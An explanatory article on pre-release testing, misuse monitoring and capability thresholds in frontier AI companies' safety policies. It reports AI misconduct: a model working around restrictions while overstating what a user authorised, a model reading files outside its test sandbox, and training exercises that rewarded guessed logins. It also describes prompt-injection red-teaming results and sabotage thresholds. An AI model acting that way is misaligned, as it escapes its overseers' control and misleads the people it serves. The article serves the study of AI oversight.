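# Testing and Misuse Detection Before Release for AI Models That Could Enable Catastrophic Harm, Including Internal Use

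## What are pre-deployment testing and misuse detection?

Pre-deployment testing checks whether a new AI model could help someone cause serious harm, and whether its safeguards work, before the developer releases it. Misuse detection begins once people are using the model. Automated systems, backed by human reviewers, search requests and answers for signs that a user wants help with something like a weapon or a cyberattack. Developers do both mainly for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. Only a few companies build these, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and until 2025 they did this work almost entirely under voluntary commitments.

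### The main terms

*Misuse* is a person using a model to cause harm, and *misalignment* is a model acting on aims or in ways its developer did not intend. For example, a company might build a homework tutor for schoolchildren that is not meant to write their essays. A pupil who has the tutor write an essay and hands it in is misusing it in a small way. If the tutor was trained to raise marks and starts setting easier questions, it is misaligned. Misuse starts with the user rather than the model, so a protection against it may do nothing about misalignment, and vice versa.

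A *safeguard* is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as training the tutor to decline to write whole essays. Another safeguard might be a *classifier*, a model that scores text for signs of a given kind of harm. The tutor's classifier would score how closely each message resembles an essay assignment. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have stopped, such as a phrasing that gets the tutor to write a finished essay. In *red-teaming*, people or programs act as adversaries. The company might pay a few teachers to pose as pupils who want the tutor to do their work. *Internal deployment* is use of a model by its developer's own staff, contractors and automated systems, before or without public release. The tutor's makers might use it to draft lesson plans months before schools can buy it.

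### Ability, protection and use

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would let users do it. This matters because users may find a way past the safeguards, and anyone who steals a model may be able to remove them. Testers prefer to use a version without safeguards because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have helped. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models that serves this purpose. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the same access for outside testers among its good practices.

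In safeguard testing, testers try to get past a product's protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an example. (A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its test results for a new model.) Professional red-teamers wrote attacks that plant hostile instructions where a model will encounter them while using a web browser. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 test environments. On Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded with the defences against such attacks switched off, and none succeeded with them on.

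The red-teamers had developed those attacks against an older model, so the zero is less reassuring than it looks. For coding tasks, Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had trained on the test scenarios. With the defences on and 200 tries per scenario, it succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers that attacker harsher than anything it expects in practice, which may be right, but the two results show how much a safeguard test's outcome depends on the effort put into the attack.

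Monitoring covers real use of a model. If a filter blocks the same user several times in quick succession, the developer has some evidence of intent to misuse the model. The UK government's catalogue lists responses ranging from a warning to a ban. Monitoring can catch misuse that no tester imagined, but only after someone has access to the model. It works best when the developer runs the model on its own machines. Once a developer publishes the weights (the model's trained parameters), anyone can download the model and run it where the developer can't monitor it.

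When one kind of evidence is weak, a developer has to rely more on the others. *Addressing Misuse*, a short undated overview of the field, describes two types of argument for releasing a model: that it lacks the dangerous ability, or that its protections would withstand a sophisticated attacker. The first argument is becoming harder to make for the most capable models. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Once a developer concedes that its model can help people make known weapons, its case for release rests on the safeguards and on its ability to notice when they fail.

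### One model from training to release

The UK government divided a model's development and deployment into stages: continued training, small-scale deployment such as internal use, large-scale deployment such as public release through an API (an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model), and irreversible steps such as publishing the weights. It advised developers to take the small or reversible steps first. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic developed in early 2026, went through the early stages in roughly that order.

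Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training, so that it sees a trend as well as a final score. Its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes early signs of very strong general ability. These signs worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before opening an early version to widespread internal use. The reviewers wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own computer systems, so they were checking mainly for misalignment, not misuse. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

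Developers also monitor training. While training Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same line, Anthropic found that some practice exercises rewarded the model for guessing login details that the exercise had not supplied. An audit then flagged about half of Anthropic's computer-use exercises as rewarding or allowing such shortcuts, and the company left those out of future training runs until it could improve them.

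Once staff start using a model, Anthropic monitors that real traffic offline, meaning that an automated system reviews conversations after they have happened. For Fable 5.1, the monitor flagged responses in which the model worked around a restriction to finish a task someone had set, sometimes overstating what that person had authorised. These made up less than 0.01% of the responses it checked, and it found no overtly malicious action. This low rate covers only behaviour the monitor can recognise. Outside testers, not Anthropic's own evaluations, caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside the sandbox they had built to contain it. This happened in one of thousands of trials on the same kind of task, and Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

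Anthropic next released Mythos Preview to only a small number of partners, for defensive security work, because its testing had found a leap in hacking ability. Working alone, the model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their developers did not know about. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model for dangerous abilities in several fields. At this limited-access stage, much of the protection comes from restricting who can use the model, although Anthropic also applied real-time classifiers and controlled who could be exempted from them.

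Mythos Preview did not reach general release that April, so the example of this final stage comes from the later model. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic described two forms of it with identical weights. Fable 5.1 was open to everyone and had stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, which the company says also block some harmless work. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and went to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the same arrangement for the next version in November. General release can therefore change who has access to a model, and under which safeguards, without changing the model itself. The UK government's catalogue also covers testing after release, with developers re-evaluating the model at regular intervals and keeping the means to withdraw it quickly.

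### Which harms count as catastrophic

Developers define catastrophic harm very differently, and a single company sometimes uses more than one definition. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For legal purposes, the company uses a much lower threshold. The Mythos Preview system card gives it as large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths from a single incident or a billion dollars of damage.

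Nearly every policy covers chemical and biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Other dangers include loss of control, in which a model acts in ways that its developer can no longer stop or correct, and runaway automation of AI research, in which models help build better models faster than anyone can check the results. Anthropic's threshold for runaway automation is two years of progress compressed into one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

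A developer's list of risk thresholds can omit a capability that leads it to withhold a model. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub in July 2026, the thresholds in the company's voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyberattack appears only in its separate legal compliance framework. Yet Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and it states that the voluntary policy did not require that decision.

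Testing before release helps most against misuse. A person who wants to misuse a model on a company's servers has to go through the company, which can test its safeguards in advance and monitor traffic afterwards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether somebody can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and how developers test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully developers train the model, how well they can examine its internal workings and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Developers do test for loss of control, but a model acting on its own may never encounter safeguards built for users.

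### From voluntary promises to law

On 21 July 2023, seven companies promised the US government that they would test their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the red-teaming promise applies to "all major public releases" of models more powerful than the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. For unreleased models, the companies promised to restrict access to the weights and watch for insiders who might leak them, but they did not promise to test a model before their own staff used it.

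That October, days before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published its catalogue of nine voluntary practices. Six came from the July promises. The government added monitoring for misuse and checks on training data, saying companies would probably need these too. It also acknowledged that a high-risk system could cause harm during internal deployment, and suggested that some models might need security controls before internal deployment began.

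At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made further promises by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to publish thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The phrase "as appropriate" lets each company decide how early to start assessing risks, and the signatories defined "frontier AI" but not "deploy". In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twenty signatories by December 2025 and twelve companies with a published policy.

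In 2025, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and the European Union published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models under its AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a framework for complying with both. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) reviews SB 53's first year.

### Is public release the right moment?

Most of this history focuses on release, which makes sense for misuse because release extends access from a small staff known to the company to the general public. The UK government acknowledged that some models may pose a significant risk only when a developer deploys them widely or irreversibly. It added that others may be dangerous even to possess, since someone could steal them before release.

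By late 2026, many people thought the emphasis on release was mistaken. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists safety evidence before release and controls on internal deployment as separate gaps in regulation.

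Some proposed remedies would delay companies' internal use of new models, while others would bring public release forward. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, proposes barring a company from using a new model internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed period has passed. The period would be ten days at first, perhaps rising to 90. Jacob Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, wants companies to use only publicly released models for their own research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor, partly because wide use would help developers find and fix misalignment.

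A rule like Patel's would have required Anthropic to offer Mythos Preview to the public before using it to build its next model, even though Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because some people might misuse it.

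## How do developers decide which models need extra protection?

Most frontier developers use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger protections. The developer writes down each threshold before any of its models reaches it, because people with a finished model and a launch date are badly placed to judge how much protection the model needs.

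### From a threat to a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, shows how a developer sets a threshold, in this case for novel chemical and biological weapons. The developer first identifies a threat, here a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes that wants to develop a new weapon able to do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. The developer then asks what stops such a team now. Anthropic's answer is that the team needs to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people. A model that could do the specialist's part would remove that obstacle, so Anthropic set its threshold at that capability. Finally, the developer chooses protections for models that reach the threshold. Anthropic's are at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, and they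 cover more kinds of use.

A threshold based on whether a model can replace a specialist depends heavily on whether the shortage of specialists is the main obstacle to causing catastrophic harm. If the main obstacle is something else, a model could replace the specialist without adding much risk. If there is another way around the shortage, a model could help people use it without reaching the threshold.

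The developer also has to choose a fixed baseline to compare the model with. Anthropic uses a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's threshold for known biological and chemical threats uses the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each new model with the slightly weaker one before it and find every time that the new one added little.

Companies differ on which threats they set thresholds for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI requires a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The same revision, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced in April 2025, moved persuasion out of the framework and into the company's other policies. It also put nuclear and radiological dangers in a research category, for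 which OpenAI was still working out threat models and tests. Measurability is the hardest of the five requirements to defend because, although a company can't enforce a threshold it can't measure, the lack of a test doesn't make a harm less likely.

### The thresholds at three companies

The table compares Anthropic's policy with version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Google DeepMind requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low.

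| Threshold | What triggers it | What the company then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use one | Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and security for the weights |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | A model can stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | Protections at least as strong, over more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
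| Anthropic: automated research | Models can replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Logs of all critical development work, ambitious security research, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and externally reviewed reports |
| OpenAI: High | A model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
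| OpenAI: Critical | A model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model |
| Google DeepMind: weapons | A model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case before general release, and security for the weights |
| Google DeepMind: AI research | AI use speeds progress well beyond historical rates, or a model can automate any Google team working on AI | A safety case before large-scale internal use too, and stronger security |

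The companies' thresholds are most similar for known weapons. OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry, like Anthropic's threshold, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create such weapons.

The developers' thresholds differ much more for AI research. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of progress. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical ability is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind gives no figure for the acceleration required. A tripling of the pace could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical threshold, though it might cross OpenAI's lower threshold, called High.

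Anthropic's policy has a fourth threshold, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A model reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily and give it enough access to sensitive systems that it could plausibly carry out lasting sabotage. A model could therefore cross the threshold without further training if staff connected it to more of the company's systems.

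OpenAI and Google DeepMind set separate thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's voluntary policy has none. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an August 2026 commentary, the blogger thezvi calls this omission odd. He understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with cyberattacks in practice.

### When a company can't tell

The thresholds are written descriptions, and no single test score corresponds to them. A company has to infer from many tests and expert opinion whether a model has reached a threshold, and it may have to act before it knows.

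In August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI could still release Astra, but the model needed stronger safeguards first.

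So for more than three weeks, OpenAI acted as though the model had crossed a threshold, though it wasn't sure that it had. This was probably the right choice, since unnecessary protections do less harm than late ones. But the framework didn't cover everything the company now wanted to do. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published between the two announcements, reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a continuing hold on its largest planned run. The reasons included the evidence on Astra and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and that it would revise it.

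Anthropic had met the same difficulty earlier in biology. In announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies end. Anthropic had turned on its stronger protections anyway, in May 2025.

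Anthropic solved its own problem of when to add protections by adding them while it was still unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. But the thresholds were also meant to give governments and rival companies a clear moment to act, and a developer's uncertainty is a weak argument for making everyone else take the same precautions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels. Each level was a set of protections that Anthropic had to have in place once its models became capable enough to need them. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

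Anthropic revised the policy several times but kept that basic structure. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also demoted one threshold, for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help, to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, it stopped requiring that level's security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are persuasive. It argued, for example, that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect a danger that came mainly from large numbers of users.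 Still, several of these changes gave the company more room for judgement.

Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, replaced the structure. Anthropic now keeps one list of protections it plans to implement whatever other companies do, and another of protections it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally".

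The lists differ most clearly on novel weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry use protections that would defeat even well-resourced attackers, with security for the model weights at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. It plans protections for its own models that are at least as strong as its existing ones and cover a wider range of uses.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a *risk report* every three to six months. In it, the company must assess the risk that remains after its protections and explain why the benefits of its models justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer approve the report. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers impose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve it too.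 Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that global risk depends on all frontier developers, so one company pausing to build better protections may not reduce it. If the others continue, the least careful of them sets the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also says one company may be unable to achieve some of the protections in its old plan. RAND's highest security level, for example, is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and RAND judged it "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

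OpenAI had allowed for the same pressure ten months earlier. AI News reported in 2025 that under the revised Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Critics reply that Anthropic dropped a commitment just as it was about to become burdensome. thezvi describes the original idea as a company agreeing in advance that if one thing happens it will do another, then keeping its word at some real sacrifice even when the rule has come to look foolish. A promise to pause is worth little if the company drops it when it would have to pause. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen.

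The old promise was weaker than it sounded, though, because Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might relax key requirements if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The new policy also keeps some conditional promises to delay. Anthropic will delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will also delay until its own protections match theirs.

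These conditions seem unlikely to hold often. In a close race with several companies, some more careful than others, Anthropic would not be far ahead, and its competitors would not all have strong protections. A promise to pause would matter most in such a race, but the new policy doesn't include one for that case. The critics are right that this is a real loss, even if Anthropic is right that it might not have kept the promise, or that keeping it might have achieved little.

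Anthropic has nonetheless taken precautions it was not obliged to take, such as withholding Mythos Preview in April. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Since April, the policy has explicitly said that Anthropic may pause when it is not obliged to. Outsiders have little basis for predicting these voluntary decisions.

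### Clarified or loosened?

Anthropic changed the wording of two thresholds in 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on each change.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" people such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The weapon had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, Version 3.3 introduced the current test, which is whether a model can substitute for scarce specialists. Anthropic says on its page about the policy that the new wording better tracks the threat the company is concerned about.

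According to thezvi, the change narrows the threshold. He accepts the replacement of specialists as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. A model that greatly speeds up a team that already has its specialist might have crossed the February threshold, but it does not cross the present one because it has replaced nobody. The rewording also makes the threshold easier to cross in one respect, so neither "clarification" nor "loosening" describes the whole change. Harm comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, which means a model can cross the threshold by helping with a less destructive weapon than before.

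Anthropic was answering the newer question when it judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare experts. A finding that the model would not significantly help an expert team would have been more reassuring.

The threshold for AI research has changed more often. In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve, which is harder because doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double the progress.

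Anthropic uses an example to show how doubling the rate of progress differs from doubling the yearly increase. In the example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) rather than the 18-fold increase that comes from doubling nine.

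In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed when AI tools do a great deal of the research but only offset a slowdown in progress from other sources, even if the overall pace would have been far lower without AI. Progress now has to run at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further if it continues.

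Anthropic's descriptions of the April change differ slightly. On its web page, the company says the change did not significantly alter the substance of the policy. In the policy's change log, it also describes the revisions as mostly clarifications, but lists "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. The July change is harder to call a clarification, because it excludes a situation in which a company might depend heavily on AI to do its research. Anthropic argues that the threshold was always meant to mark the start of a self-reinforcing process, and that a steady pace is not a sign of one. thezvi found the new wording of this threshold harder to parse "but fine".

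Later events count against the idea that Anthropic had rewritten the threshold to avoid crossing it. In August the company estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. No one can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much.

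Then, on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing to the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. As Zinner points out, by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it has already happened, so a company that waits for the evidence will respond late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because it did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

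Anthropic also said it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold. Its policy already lists what it plans to do at this point, including detailed logging of its own AI development and assessments of its models' alignment, but does not require the company to stop. Version 3.4 of the policy was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

### Scoring the frameworks

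In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk-management principles from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from any of them on each criterion would have scored 52%. The companies could therefore improve substantially by copying one another, but almost half of the available marks were for things that none of them had yet written down. Almost all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a capability threshold at which the company would pause development, and a systematic way of looking for unknown risks.

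The scores apply to documents, so a company could score badly despite testing its models thoroughly, or score well on a framework it ignores. The scores also reflect a judgement that methods from older industries suit AI, and a company might reasonably reply that nobody can yet meet some of the criteria. A low-scoring company with weak models may be less dangerous than a high-scoring one with very capable models. A low score does mean that the company has put little in writing that outsiders could hold it to. The study appeared in December 2025, so Anthropic's score is for the policy it has since rewritten. The rewrite presumably would not raise its marks for specifying when it would pause.

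### Why no company gives a number

None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind states its limit as a probability of catastrophe. Other industries set limits in roughly this way. Aviation regulators, for example, expect failures that would destroy a large airliner to happen only about once in a billion flight hours.

Anthropic introduced its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the August report rates the risk from misaligned models in words, as low. It breaks that risk into the probability that a given kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that protections would fail to prevent. In principle, a company could put a number on each and multiply them. As thezvi remarks, this works if you can measure these things.

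A simple calculation shows why the risk of misuse is hard to estimate. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to use a model for a catastrophic attack. Each has a one in 100 chance of getting past the safeguards, and for anyone who does, the model's help raises the chance of success by one in 1,000. The added risk is then 10 × 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000 a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. If each of the three could be ten times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from one in ten to one in ten million a year.

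Developers can't narrow the range quickly through experience. If an event has never happened in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/n. Showing this way that the risk is under one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by testing parts separately and counting part failures over millions of flights. AI developers have no comparable record, and people trying to misuse a model change their methods when the safeguards change.

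Amodei objects to treating AI as having a fixed probability of disaster. He is right that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, but a limit would still give developers a target, as it does for airlines, whose actions also affect the chance of a crash. The companies are more likely reluctant to publish a limit because the figure would be hard to defend. A company would have to justify both its estimate and its claim that the public should accept that much risk.

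A usable risk limit would have to specify the harm, the period it covers, and whether it applies to one model, one company or the whole industry. If ten developers each kept their risk to one in 10,000 a year, the total risk over ten years would be about one in 100. Somebody other than the developers would probably have to decide whether that was acceptable and divide the permitted risk among them.

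The limit would also need a rule for uncertainty. With a limit of one in 1,000 a year, the model in the calculation above passes on its central estimate of one in 10,000. But if the pessimistic end of the range must also fall below the limit, it fails by a factor of 100.

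## How is a model tested for dangerous capabilities?

Developers test what a model could help someone do in three main ways. They give it questions and tasks that a computer can mark, they ask specialists to work with it on realistic problems, and they run *uplift studies*, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that each method relies on different assumptions about who the attacker is.

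Some methods take much more time and effort than others, so testers often start with the quickest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies, describes a tiered system in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025. AISI first runs automated tests, which take a few days. If the results are worrying, it spends another week or two on closer testing by hand. A large jump in ability can lead to several weeks of expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. This system saves a lot of effort, but if the automated tests miss a jump in ability, testers won't go on to the slower methods that might have found it.

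### Automated tests

An automated test is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking guide, usually written by experts in the subject. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. For open-ended answers, AISI has another language model apply the guide and calibrates that model's marks against those of human experts. In longer tests, the model works as an *agent*, meaning it has software tools and can take many steps on its own. AISI's cyber tests are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent has to find something hidden in a target computer system. Testers compare the model's score with those of human experts or earlier models.

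Such a test costs little to run once it is written, so a developer can repeat it on several snapshots of a model and cover many subjects. But it is hard to know what a score means outside the test. This is easier to judge for cyberattacks, because testers can build a practice system and see whether an attack on it works. In biology, testers cannot let a model make a dangerous pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes or mark written plans. Anthropic intends to retire one of its automated biology tests because it doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work. The test's marking scheme can reject approaches that might succeed and accept ones that would fail in a laboratory.

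The questions may also have appeared in the model's training data. OpenAI worried about this after Astra got a perfect score on a cybersecurity benchmark, so it also used a new internal test and an expert-led assessment. Anthropic based two of its biology tests on unpublished data for the same reason.

AISI advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. A model can answer every question in a set correctly and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't tell when its answers are wrong.

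### Expert red-teaming

In a capability evaluation, red-teaming means that specialists such as virologists, chemists and security researchers spend hours or days with a model to see how much help they can get from it. AISI sometimes gives its experts a scenario with defined steps, and sometimes only a broad goal.

For Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic had experts develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it supplied insights that few experts could. The experts also rated how feasible each plan was, from 0 to 3.

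The experts' comments can be more useful than their scores. Those who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it offered optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then readily revised the plan. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, and a model has not done so if the team still needs a specialist to catch its mistakes.

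Red-teaming depends on people who are hard to find, so it covers fewer subjects than automated tests. AISI says testers usually try each scenario only once. The ratings are also subjective. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0.

### Uplift studies

Developers want to know how much a model adds to what people can already do, and an uplift study comes closest to measuring this. Usually one group has the model and the internet, and a control group has only the internet.

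Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials of this kind. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who had Claude 4 models with safeguards removed scored much higher than the control group, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. A similar experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models.

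Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley ran a broader study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). ("In silico" means on a computer.) Novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with models also did better than experts using the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't drawing on the models' full capabilities.

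Results from real laboratories are much less clear. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight participants carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical skills that are hard to put into words may be less of a barrier than many had thought. The evidence for this is weak because the pilot was small and the procedures were simple.

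Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger laboratory trial, whose results the research group Active Site published in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on tasks that together represented a virology workflow. The whole workflow was completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without, a difference of one person. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes both a slight hindrance and a more than doubled success rate.

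The results of the written studies and the laboratory trial are compatible, because someone can write a much better plan with a model's help and still contaminate the samples. The laboratory result is more relevant to whether a novice could make a weapon, but it applies to models from the middle of 2025. Developers had released several generations of more capable models by the time they had to decide about Mythos 5.2.

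### Why a small trial can't rule out a modest uplift

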